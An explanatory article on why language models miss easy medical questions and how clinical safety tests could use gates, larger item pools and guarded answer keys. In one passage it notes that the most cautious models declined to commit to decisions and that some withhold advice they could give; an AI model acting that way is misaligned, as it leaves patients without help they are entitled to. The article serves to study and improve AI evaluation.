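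An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in 28.4% of cases. As in the study of the public, good advice from a model often did not change what people did.

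Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths in the trial to the AI. But if a model seriously harmed one patient in 1,600, there would be roughly a 5% chance that a trial with about 4,700 patients in the AI group would include no such case. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

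## Why would a model miss an easy question and answer a hard one?

A trial large enough to detect rare severe harms would be slow and expensive. If researchers knew why models miss easy questions, they could write questions designed to expose dangerous gaps. Several explanations have some experimental support, and more than one can apply to the same mistake. However, few of the experiments checked whether people find the questions easy.

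### Facts that people forget and facts that models have rarely read

Exam candidates struggle with facts they seldom use and with long, detailed case descriptions, but a model may have little trouble with either. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* explains that training gives higher probability to text sequences that are common in the training data. A model could therefore correctly answer a question about a rare disease that fills many textbook pages, yet miss a practical point that every nurse knows but few people write down.

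The best way to test whether models miss easy questions because the facts are rare in their training text would be to count how often each fact appears there, then compare a model's accuracy on common and rare facts that people find equally easy. If frequency made no difference, the explanation would be wrong. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models without access to their training data.

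Simple formatting instructions provide some indirect evidence. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 25 types of instruction that a program can check. GPT-5 added a title in 99.5% of the cases that required one, but wrote entirely in capital letters in only 80.4% of the cases that required it, although most people would find both tasks trivial. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned which tokens contain lowercase letters. A similar problem might explain why models left "data" out of their Spelling Bee answers, but neither study tested whether tokens were the cause.

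Familiar wording did not make success more likely. Dong and colleagues measured how predictable each prompt was to two small models, and used this to predict which prompts the models would follow. The predictions scored 0.497 and 0.529, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This counts against the idea that models do better on requests that resemble their training text, but it doesn't show whether they do better on facts that appear often in that text.

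How difficult people find a question still predicts some of the models' mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 98.4% of easy questions, 97.3% of moderate ones and 93.2% of difficult ones on Japan's medical exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. One likely reason is that textbooks and websites repeat the facts that students most need to know. If so, uneven training text would leave models with few gaps in standard exam knowledge and more in the parts of everyday clinical practice that people rarely write down.

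### Familiar cases with one important difference

A model may also recognise a familiar kind of case and overlook the detail that changes the answer. People make a similar mistake when they keep using a familiar solution that no longer fits the problem, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect.

The mARC-QA test uses clinical scenarios designed to produce this mistake. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that OpenAI's o1 and the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models of the time did poorly on it compared with physicians and were overconfident in their answers. The comparison makes this test more relevant than most tests of the effect, because it shows that the scenarios were easier for physicians than for the models.

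Newer models seem to have largely overcome the problem on mARC-QA. Alaa and Bernardo (2026) gave the test to reasoning models from five families and found that the strong ones avoided the traps. Testing the models on new scenarios would show whether they have become more flexible in general or have only learned to handle this kind of trap.

A larger test gives less reassuring results. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of nearly identical cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair contains different key evidence, which changes the correct diagnosis. They tested 17 systems and report that the leading models were accurate on the original cases but, after diagnosing the first case in a pair correctly, often gave the same diagnosis for the second.

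GPT-5 overlooked the key evidence in just over 35% of its errors. In the others it mentioned the evidence but analysed it too little or explained it away. These cases may still be hard for people, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs of diseases that were almost equally likely without the key evidence. Four physicians checked the quality of 1,500 pairs, but that check doesn't show how many doctors would have diagnosed the altered cases correctly.

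In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, left the case unchanged and replaced the familiar correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was the right choice for 68 of the questions. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Three other models each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers.

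Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning through the medicine should do equally well on both versions. But the new version is also harder, because a candidate who would recognise the right treatment in a list may choose the second-best one when the right one is missing. Without results from doctors on the same 68 questions, the study can't show that models depend on familiar answers more than people do. If doctors' scores fell as much, the drop would do little to explain why models miss questions that people find easy.

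Familiar patterns can also help a model answer hard questions. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave three models the answer options without the questions. The models typically chose correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They may have used clues in the options or remembered the questions from training. Either way, the extra marks on hard questions could create a false gap between hard and easy questions, as contamination does.

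### Small changes to the question

A model may answer a question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. Cocchieri and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 medical exam questions, each in seven versions with the same medical content. One version was the original. Three others removed the option letters, replaced them with Roman numerals, or always put the right answer last. The remaining three asked for the three wrong options, replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options", or removed the options and asked for a free-text answer.

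The table shows each model's average accuracy across the seven versions, the share of questions it got right in every version, and the share on which its choice never changed, whether right or wrong.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all seven | Same choice in all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
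| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |

One version of the questions accounts for most of GPT-5-mini's drop from 84.4% to 58.0%. The model scored 64.1% when "None of the provided options" was the right answer and at least 80.8% on each of the other versions, so it could not have got all seven versions right on more than 64.1% of questions. Bedi and colleagues made the same change, which tests more than sensitivity to format.

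Requiring seven correct answers also makes occasional slips count for more. A model with a 97% chance of answering each version correctly would get all seven right only 81% of the time. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once, so they can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary variation between runs. They also gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash little time to reason, which may have lowered their scores.

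Dong and colleagues compared the effect of changing a prompt with that of rerunning it unchanged. They wrote nine variants of each of 541 formatting tasks. Three variants reworded the request, three added a compatible extra requirement, and three changed a detail such as the number of words. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of the original tasks. It passed every one of several repeated runs on 85.6% of tasks, but passed all ten versions, the original and its nine variants, on only 71.0%. Changing the prompt therefore caused more failures than random variation alone would explain.

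The effect depended heavily on the model and the instruction. On instructions about length, such as writing at least 400 words, GPT-5 passed 96.0% of individual prompts and passed all ten prompts in 88.0% of sets. Qwen3-32B passed 83.1% of individual prompts but passed all ten in only 40.0% of sets. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many of Qwen3-8B's responses fail.

The overall result overstates how sensitive models are to rewording, because most of these failures came from versions that also changed the task. Across all instructions, GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks, 90.4% when it also had to pass the three reworded versions, and 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions. The remaining versions changed the task slightly, such as by asking for 450 words instead of 400, or added a requirement, which makes the response harder to plan.

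Irrelevant details can also lower accuracy on medical questions. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added ten medically unimportant sentences to each of 512 MedQA cases and asked nine models for a diagnosis without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 38.9% to 29.5%. Its accuracy stayed at 39.0% when the added sentences were replaced with blank space of the same length, so the content of the sentences caused the drop, not the extra length. Larger models such as GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 lost much less accuracy.

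Patients often include irrelevant details, so this weakness could matter in practice. But none of these studies shows that rewording affects easy medical questions more than hard ones. Testing that would require several wordings of each question, and questions whose difficulty for people is known. If accuracy varied no more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording, sensitivity to wording could not explain the missed easy questions.

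### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Some of ChatGPT Health's replies named diabetic ketoacidosis and still advised waiting a day or two. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in cancer care, where models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but made a different final decision on 3.1% to 9.1% of items. The paper treats this as a failure to act on knowledge the models had, but a model can mention a treatment while listing possibilities without having worked out that it is the right one. The gap was largest in the most cautious models, so some of it may reflect reluctance to commit, much as some models withhold advice they could give.

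Researchers have also looked for information that models contain but don't use in their answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages. Physicians had labelled 144 of the messages hazardous, but the model flagged only 65 of those in its replies. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell hazardous from harmless messages using the model's internal activity. The probe had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous message above a random harmless one.

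The model flagged 45% of hazards, and the paper describes the 53-point difference between that figure and the 98.2% as a gap between knowledge and action. But the two figures measure different things. As in the triage studies, a model can rank cases well and still have too high a threshold for flagging them.

The probe may also have relied partly on where a message came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that detected only the source would score about 83% on the same measure. This can't account for the full 98.2%, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the model had recognised the danger.

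If the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, changing the relevant internal activity might correct its answers. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. The best one corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. Another method changed none of the answers, even though it had identified thousands of internal features associated with hazards. These results don't rule out unused knowledge, because the methods may have been too crude, but they show that researchers can find relevant information inside a model without being able to use it to correct the model's answers.

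*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model has to choose a letter. The paper is the companion to the study in which some models recommended emergency care in free text but chose a less urgent letter. It uses the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes and three small open-weight models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B.

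The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They picked out features that responded to medical text. In all 60 cases, these features were active while the models processed the patient's case but inactive just before the models chose a letter. Features linked to the answer instructions were active at that point instead.

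This suggests that the models lose track of the patient when they answer, but other results in the paper suggest the explanation is not that simple. The table shows how well a probe could identify emergencies from each model's internal activity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | During the case, letter format | Just before the answer, letter format | Just before the answer, free text |
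|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The signal was about as weak before a free-text answer as before a letter, so its weakness can't explain why the two formats gave different results. Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable letter in about three-quarters of cases, although the probe detected almost no sign of urgency just before the answer. Information about the patient must have reached the answer in a way the probe did not detect.

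Choosing a letter instead of answering in free text lowered accuracy for one model and raised it for another. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases with letters and 71.7% with free text, while Gemma 3 12B was right in 81.7% with letters and 71.7% with free text. Reassigning the letters to different options raised the smaller model's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, so most of its shortfall with letters came from the way the original options were laid out.

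Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. When they altered features linked to the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. They plan to copy internal activity from one run into another at the point where the model answers. If this reliably corrected wrong answers, it would be much stronger evidence that the failure happens at that point.

### Does extra reasoning spoil simple answers?

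Reasoning at length may lead a model from a correct answer to a wrong one. The clearest example so far is the test of nested sentences, where a reasoning step lowered accuracy on some of the simple sentences. Chen and colleagues classed 22% of GPT-5's errors on MedEinst as overthinking, in which the model explained away the key evidence. They did not base this on a comparison with GPT-5 answering without reasoning, so the reasoning may not have caused these errors.

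In an additional experiment on triage, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to think like a frontline clinician before choosing how soon a patient needed care. Both Claude models scored lower with extended thinking than without it: Opus 4.6 scored 81.7% rather than 86.7%, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.3% rather than 85.0%. On 60 vignettes, those differences are three cases and one case, and each model answered each vignette once. The extra errors were mostly over-triage rather than missed emergencies. The researchers offer the result only as a hypothesis.

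Most other evidence suggests that reasoning helps. Dong and colleagues found that models usually followed simple instructions more reliably with more reasoning, especially GPT-5-mini, but Qwen3-32B became less reliable. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.6 Sol miss fewer of the easiest Dutch word puzzles. The strong reasoning models that Alaa and Bernardo tested avoided traps that had caught earlier models.

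Overthinking therefore seems unlikely to be the general reason current leading models miss easy questions, although it may cause some of the errors. A direct test would give the same model medical questions that nearly all candidates answer correctly, repeating each one many times with reasoning on and many times with it off. If the model made no more errors with reasoning on, overthinking could not explain them.

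### Missing knowledge or unstable use of it?

Suppose a model tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week. If it gives the same advice however the patient asks, it has probably never learned the correct schedule or has learned a wrong one. If it usually says "once a week" but changes its answer when the patient mentions a holiday, it has learned the schedule but doesn't use it reliably. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

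Repeating and rewording a question can help show whether a model lacks the knowledge to answer it. GPT-5-mini chose the same answer in all seven ReMedQA versions for 62.8% of questions and the correct answer in all seven for 58.0%, so it gave the same wrong answer every time for roughly 5%. These questions are the most likely examples of missing knowledge, though wrong answer keys could account for many of them. For the other 37%, its choice changed at least once, usually in only one or two versions.

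A changed answer does not prove that the model knows the fact, because a model that is guessing will also change its answers. The proportion of correct answers across versions of the question is more informative. A model that is right in six of seven versions probably knows the fact, while one that is right in only two may be guessing.

GPT-5-mini also tended to miss the same questions across versions. If its errors in each version had fallen on questions at random, it would have answered only about 29% of the questions correctly in all seven versions, half the actual figure. Sensitivity to format therefore can't fully explain the errors.

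A model that lacks the relevant knowledge needs better training data or a reliable source to consult when it answers. Clinician-written evidence greatly reduced high-risk errors in the radiology test, which suggests that providing a source can work. A source helps less if the model already has the fact but fails to use it in some situations.

Models may become more consistent when trained on varied versions of a task. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on variants of their formatting tasks, the share of tasks it passed in all ten versions rose steadily to more than 45%. Training on general instructions slightly lowered that share. They also had models write several responses and used a program to pick one that met the requirements. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B with one.

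This method depends on being able to check the answer. A program can count words, and it could compare a methotrexate dose with a list of safe limits. It can't as easily determine which of three replies to a patient with chest pain is right, so choosing among them would require a clinician or another model, which might make the same mistake.

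## How can a test keep a high total from covering a dangerous gap?

A model that wrongly tells arthritis patients to take methotrexate every day may lose only one mark. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 30 are safety-critical. A model that misses all 30 and answers everything else correctly scores 97%, the same as a model that misses only 30 questions about rare enzymes.

A test can add a safety gate, which is a separate condition on the 30 safety-critical items. A model that fails the gate fails the test, whatever its total. Under compensatory scoring alone, correct answers on ordinary items make up for wrong answers on dangerous ones. Raising the pass mark is a poor remedy, because it would have to be 99.7% to guarantee that a model missed no more than three safety-critical items, and that would also reject models whose only mistakes were harmless.

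### Gates in exams for people

Japan's medical licensing exam has 400 questions and combines several gates. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025), the announcement of the February 2025 results, gives the conditions for passing:

- at least 160 of 200 points on the compulsory questions, where case-based questions are worth three points and the others one
- at least 221 of 300 points on the remaining questions
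- no more than three prohibited answers.

A candidate who scored 155 points on the compulsory questions and a perfect 300 on the rest would fail with 91% of all points, while one who scored 160 and 221 would pass with 76%. A candidate who chose four prohibited answers but made no other mistakes would also fail, despite scoring at least 488 out of 500.

A prohibited answer is an option that could do grave harm if a doctor acted on it. When Japan introduced questions with prohibited answers in the 1990s, the Ministry of Health and Welfare (1998) said they should cover matters that lead directly to a patient's death or the irreversible loss of an organ's function. Each exam has about ten such questions, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*.

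The ministry's rule is quite lenient because it allows three prohibited choices. *KokushiMD-10* (2025), which tests 33 models on ten Japanese health-care exams, incorrectly describes a single prohibited choice as an automatic failure. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of choosing the prohibited answer on each of ten questions. The candidate would fail about 65% of the time if one such answer were enough, but only about 1.3% under the actual rule. The rule can catch someone who repeatedly makes dangerous choices, but it would miss a model with one stable gap, such as the methotrexate schedule, because that gap would produce only one prohibited answer.

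Japan's national exam for pharmacists is similar. For 2026, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第111回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について* requires candidates to score at least 426 points overall, choose no more than two prohibited answers, and meet a separate condition on compulsory questions.

South Korea's medical exam requires at least 40% in every session and 60% overall. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a benchmark that includes image questions, applies this rule to most of the questions from the 2022 and 2023 exams. All five proprietary models passed both years. Of 32 general open models, 9 passed in 2022 and 12 in 2023.

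A minimum of 40% leaves room for large gaps. On the 2023 exam, GPT-5-mini scored 95.2% on the 228 questions from the later sessions but only 70% on a separately scored block of 20. It could have missed six more of those 20 and still met the minimum. For a set of safety-critical questions, a 40% minimum would be far too low.

### How models have done under the Japanese rules

GPT-4 narrowly met both pass marks on 262 questions without images from the February 2023 National Medical Licensing Examination. *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination* reports 82.7% on the compulsory questions, where the pass mark was 80.0%, and 77.2% on the rest, where it was 74.6%.

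Prohibited answers need a separate count, since a wrong answer isn't always a prohibited one. *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options* reports an October 2024 test of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 on 15 questions from the 2019 to 2024 exams that contained a prohibited option. Each model had to give the right answer, then identify the prohibited one. In Japanese, GPT-4 answered 12 questions correctly and identified 11 prohibited options, while o1 answered all 15 correctly and identified 13.

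On two questions, o1 chose the right treatment but did not identify the dangerous alternative. It would get full marks for both answers on an exam, but a patient who asked whether the dangerous alternative was safe might get a bad answer. The study used only 15 questions and two models that now have successors, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

By 2025 the leading models were far above the pass marks. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all passed both sections of the 2019 and 2025 exams, and that each lost fewer than 10 of the 200 compulsory points. Some of their errors came from selecting several options when only one was correct. Those might be mistakes about the format more than about medicine, but they would count as failures under a strict gate.

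The newest results come from *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested open-weight models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The table shows their results on the 2026 exam. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a missed question loses one point, or three if it is a case-based compulsory question. Kimi K2.6 with thinking missed 16 questions and lost 20 points, so two of the missed questions were worth three points.

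| Model | Points out of 500 | Questions missed out of 400 | Three-point questions missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with thinking | 480 | 16 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 with thinking | 481 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking | 475 | 17 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 without thinking | 472 | 26 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 without thinking | 456 | 38 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking | 458 | 36 | 3 |

With thinking on, no model lost more than 25 points, so all three scored at least 175 of the 200 compulsory points and at least 275 of the other 300. They comfortably met the compulsory pass mark. We can't tell from the points whether they met the third condition. Each model gave 16 or 17 wrong answers, and it would have failed that condition if four of them were prohibited ones.

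The compulsory questions are meant to cover what every new doctor must know, so one might expect models to miss fewer of them. Across the 2025 and 2026 exams, the three models with thinking on missed three-point questions (12 of 300, or 4.0%) at almost the same rate as the others (98 of 2,100, or 4.7%). This might be a faint sign of unevenness, but the three-point questions may not be much easier than the rest, and there are no candidate results for them to check this against. Only Kimi K2.6 is listed as having received the images, so some of the other models' misses may be due to missing images.

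Human candidates' results don't show how often prohibited answers cause a failure either. Obunsha's *2026年 医師国家試験の合格率は91.6％！* (2026) reports that 9,139 of 9,980 candidates passed in 2026 (91.6%), but it does not separate those who failed because of prohibited answers from those who fell short on points.

### Other ways to score a model

Instead of using a gate, a test can give dangerous mistakes more weight. If each of the 30 safety-critical items in the 1,000-item test counted ten times as much as an ordinary item, the model that missed them all would score 76% instead of 97%. But a model that missed 300 ordinary items and no dangerous ones would also score 76%. The scoring is still compensatory, meaning that correct ordinary answers can offset dangerous mistakes, so the first model looks mediocre when it is dangerous. Someone also has to choose the weight, which means deciding how many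 correct ordinary answers make up for a fatal dosing error.

Japan's three-point questions are a mild form of weighting. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 both missed 17 questions in 2026, but DeepSeek missed three more of the three-point questions. It scored six points lower out of 500, a difference few readers of a ranking would notice.

A score can also penalise a miss more when the item is easy. Suppose two models each get 7 out of 10, but one misses three items that 20% of people answer correctly and the other misses three that 90% answer correctly. If each miss subtracts the proportion of people who answer that item correctly, the first model loses 0.6 points and the second loses 2.7. This reveals non-monotonic failure, where a model misses easy items but answers harder ones. But it doesn't measure danger, because a model would lose more points for missing an easy question about scurvy than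 for missing a hard one about a patient with pressure on the spinal nerves.

A study in the *Journal of Medical Systems* used a score of this kind, the capability comparison score, on eight models from early 2025. *LLMs Near Physician Diagnosis but Lag in Triage*, a news report on the study, explains that the score penalises errors on easy items and rewards correct answers on hard ones. Success on hard cases can therefore make up for failure on easy ones. The score ranked the models in broadly the same order as accuracy did.

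The triage test had 48 short cases, 12 at each of four levels of urgency. Another measure, safety of advice, was the share of recommendations at least as urgent as the correct one. A model that sent every patient to the emergency department would score 100%. The researchers also reported over-triage, or recommending more urgent care than necessary, and readers need to consider the two measures together. When the researchers showed the models 47 solved cases before each new one, the models missed fewer urgent cases but over-triaged more often.

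In an adaptive test, content rules can make the program include basic questions that it would otherwise skip, but those answers need a separate score. In Zheng and colleagues' adaptive test, o1 received a θ of 2.42 after 73 items. Suppose the program had added five items as easy as the easiest in the bank and o1 had missed all five. Its θ would have fallen to about 2.0, according to a rough calculation that assumes every item has a discrimination of 1. That would have moved o1 from first to about seventh of the 38 models. A reader who saw only θ would have thought o1 was slightly weaker, without knowing that it had missed all five basic questions.

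Testers can also run each item several times and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. If a model gives a dangerous answer 20% of the time, one run has a 20% chance of exposing it, five runs have a 67% chance, and ten runs have an 89% chance. The worst reply matters because any patient could receive it. Testers should also reword the question in some of the runs.

Zheng and colleagues suggest a mandatory "safety-and-fundamentals" gate with "hard-stop items", which would fail a model immediately if it answered one wrong. They also want adaptive tests to move beyond multiple choice to tasks that resemble clinical work, with scoring that others can audit. Until such tests exist, they recommend other safety evaluations before deployment, such as checklists of fundamentals or adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke failures. They do not specify how many items the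 gate should have or who should choose them.

### How many items does a gate need?

A model that passes a short gate may still fail often. If its true failure rate is p and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets n items right in a row is

(1 − p)^n

A model that gives no dangerous answers on a 30-question safety test could still give them to nearly one such question in ten. The upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is 9.5%, because a model that fails at that rate still has a 5% chance of a perfect result. For n questions without a miss, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 questions without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

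The same calculation applies to the triage studies. A model that under-triaged none of the 12 emergencies in the 48-case test could still have a miss rate of up to 22%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 each caught all 28 psychiatric emergencies in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, but their miss rates could still be as high as about 10%.

Short gates also reject good models. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 26% chance of failing a 30-item gate. The table shows the chance of passing each of four gates.

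| True failure rate | 30 items, no misses allowed | 30 items, one miss allowed | 300 items, no misses allowed | 3,000 items, no misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 18% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 96% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | Over 99.9% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

Allowing one miss on 30 items nearly eliminates the unfair failures of the 99% model, but a model with a 10% failure rate would then pass 18% of the time instead of 4%. Only adding items reduces both kinds of error at once. With about 7,750 items and three misses allowed, a pass would still show a failure rate below 0.1%, and a model that fails once in 5,000 questions would pass 93% of the time, compared with 55% on 3,000 items with no misses allowed.

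Real exam results suggest that a strict gate would fail many current models and most people. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports results on 437 questions that at least 90% of students answered correctly. GPT-5 missed 11 of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 7. If an examiner drew 30 of these questions at random, GPT-5 would have about a 45% chance of getting them all right and Gemini about 61%. A student who answers 95% of such questions correctly would have a 21% chance. This helps explain why Japan allows three prohibited answers. It also supports choosing gate questions by how dangerous a mistake would be, since many of the 437 easy questions probably aren't safety-critical.

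A large gate is cheap to run. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running a benchmark of 59,254 items would cost about $1,475, or 2.5 cents an item. At that price, 3,000 items would cost about $75, and they would take a little over seven hours to run at the average speed of their models. Writing 3,000 good items and having clinicians check them would cost far more.

Asking 30 questions 100 times each also gives 3,000 answers, but it can show only that the model answers those 30 reliably. It doesn't test any drug or symptom those questions leave out. Even 3,000 different questions support a claim only about questions like them. If the gate contains no questions from worried parents, a perfect score doesn't show how the model would answer them.

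Failures also tend to cluster by topic. If a 30-item gate covers ten topics with three items each, a perfect score on the three toxicology items is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in toxicology. Testers need enough items on each topic to rule out a gap there, so a gate for a narrow tool, such as one that answers questions about medicines, can be much smaller than one for a general medical chatbot.

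### Choosing and checking the items

A faulty answer key does much more damage in a gate than in an ordinary test. On a 1,000-item exam, one wrong key lowers a good model's score by 0.1 percentage points. In a gate with hard-stop items, every model that knows the right answer fails because of it. If 2.9% of keys are wrong, as Google's physicians judged for MedQA, a gate of 30 randomly chosen items has a 59% chance of containing at least one. A gate of 3,000 would contain about 87, so it couldn't show a failure rate below 0.1%.

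Even national examiners make such mistakes. In 2025, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare accepted more than one answer to a compulsory question because its wording was unclear. A gate for models needs the same kind of post-exam review that human candidates get, with clinicians reading every failed item before anyone concludes that the model is unsafe. Developers should be able to contest an answer key, as long as the people who decide the dispute don't work for them.

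The people choosing the items have to judge both how much harm a wrong answer would do and how easy each item is. Clinicians can rate the harm, but they will sometimes disagree, as they did about whether the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test needed emergency care. A hard-stop item should be one on which nearly all of them agree. Contested items can still go into a larger set that allows for some misses. Data on how candidates answer can show which items are easy. A gate for safety alone doesn't need easy items, but one meant to test "basic safety-critical knowledge" needs items that are both easy and dangerous to get wrong.

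Which questions belong in the gate also depends on how the tool will be used. A question about methotrexate belongs there for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, but is much less relevant to software that summarises radiology reports. Hospitals and professional bodies are better placed to choose the questions than a developer, who could leave out those its own model misses. They also know which errors have harmed their patients.

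If every gate item describes an emergency, a model can pass by sending everyone to hospital. So a gate for triage should include similar cases in which the patient can safely wait, and set a limit on unnecessary referrals. The items should also require the model to recommend what the patient should do, as it would in use, because a model can name an emergency and still recommend waiting.

### Leaks and repeated attempts

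A gate would soon stop working if its questions were published, because developers could train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. The model would then pass without being any safer on similar questions. It might learn that methotrexate is taken weekly and still get the schedule for another weekly medicine wrong. Small gates are especially vulnerable because a developer needs to fix only 30 answers.

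Keeping the items secret reduces this risk but makes the answer keys harder to check. As a compromise, testers can publish the rules for writing and scoring items, along with some retired examples, and let independent clinicians inspect the items in use under a confidentiality agreement. Testers can also draw new items for each attempt from a large pool and reword them. If a model does much better on old items than on new ones of the same kind, a likely explanation is that the old items leaked or the model was trained to pass the gate.

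Repeated attempts weaken a safety gate even when no test items leak. A model with a 10% failure rate has only a 4% chance of answering all 30 items on a test correctly. But if a company submits 20 versions with that failure rate, each tested on new items, there is a 58% chance that at least one will pass. The company could then release that version as having passed the gate. To prevent this, whoever runs the gate should record every attempt and publish the number with the result, or require a version that passes after earlier failures to pass again on a larger set of new items.
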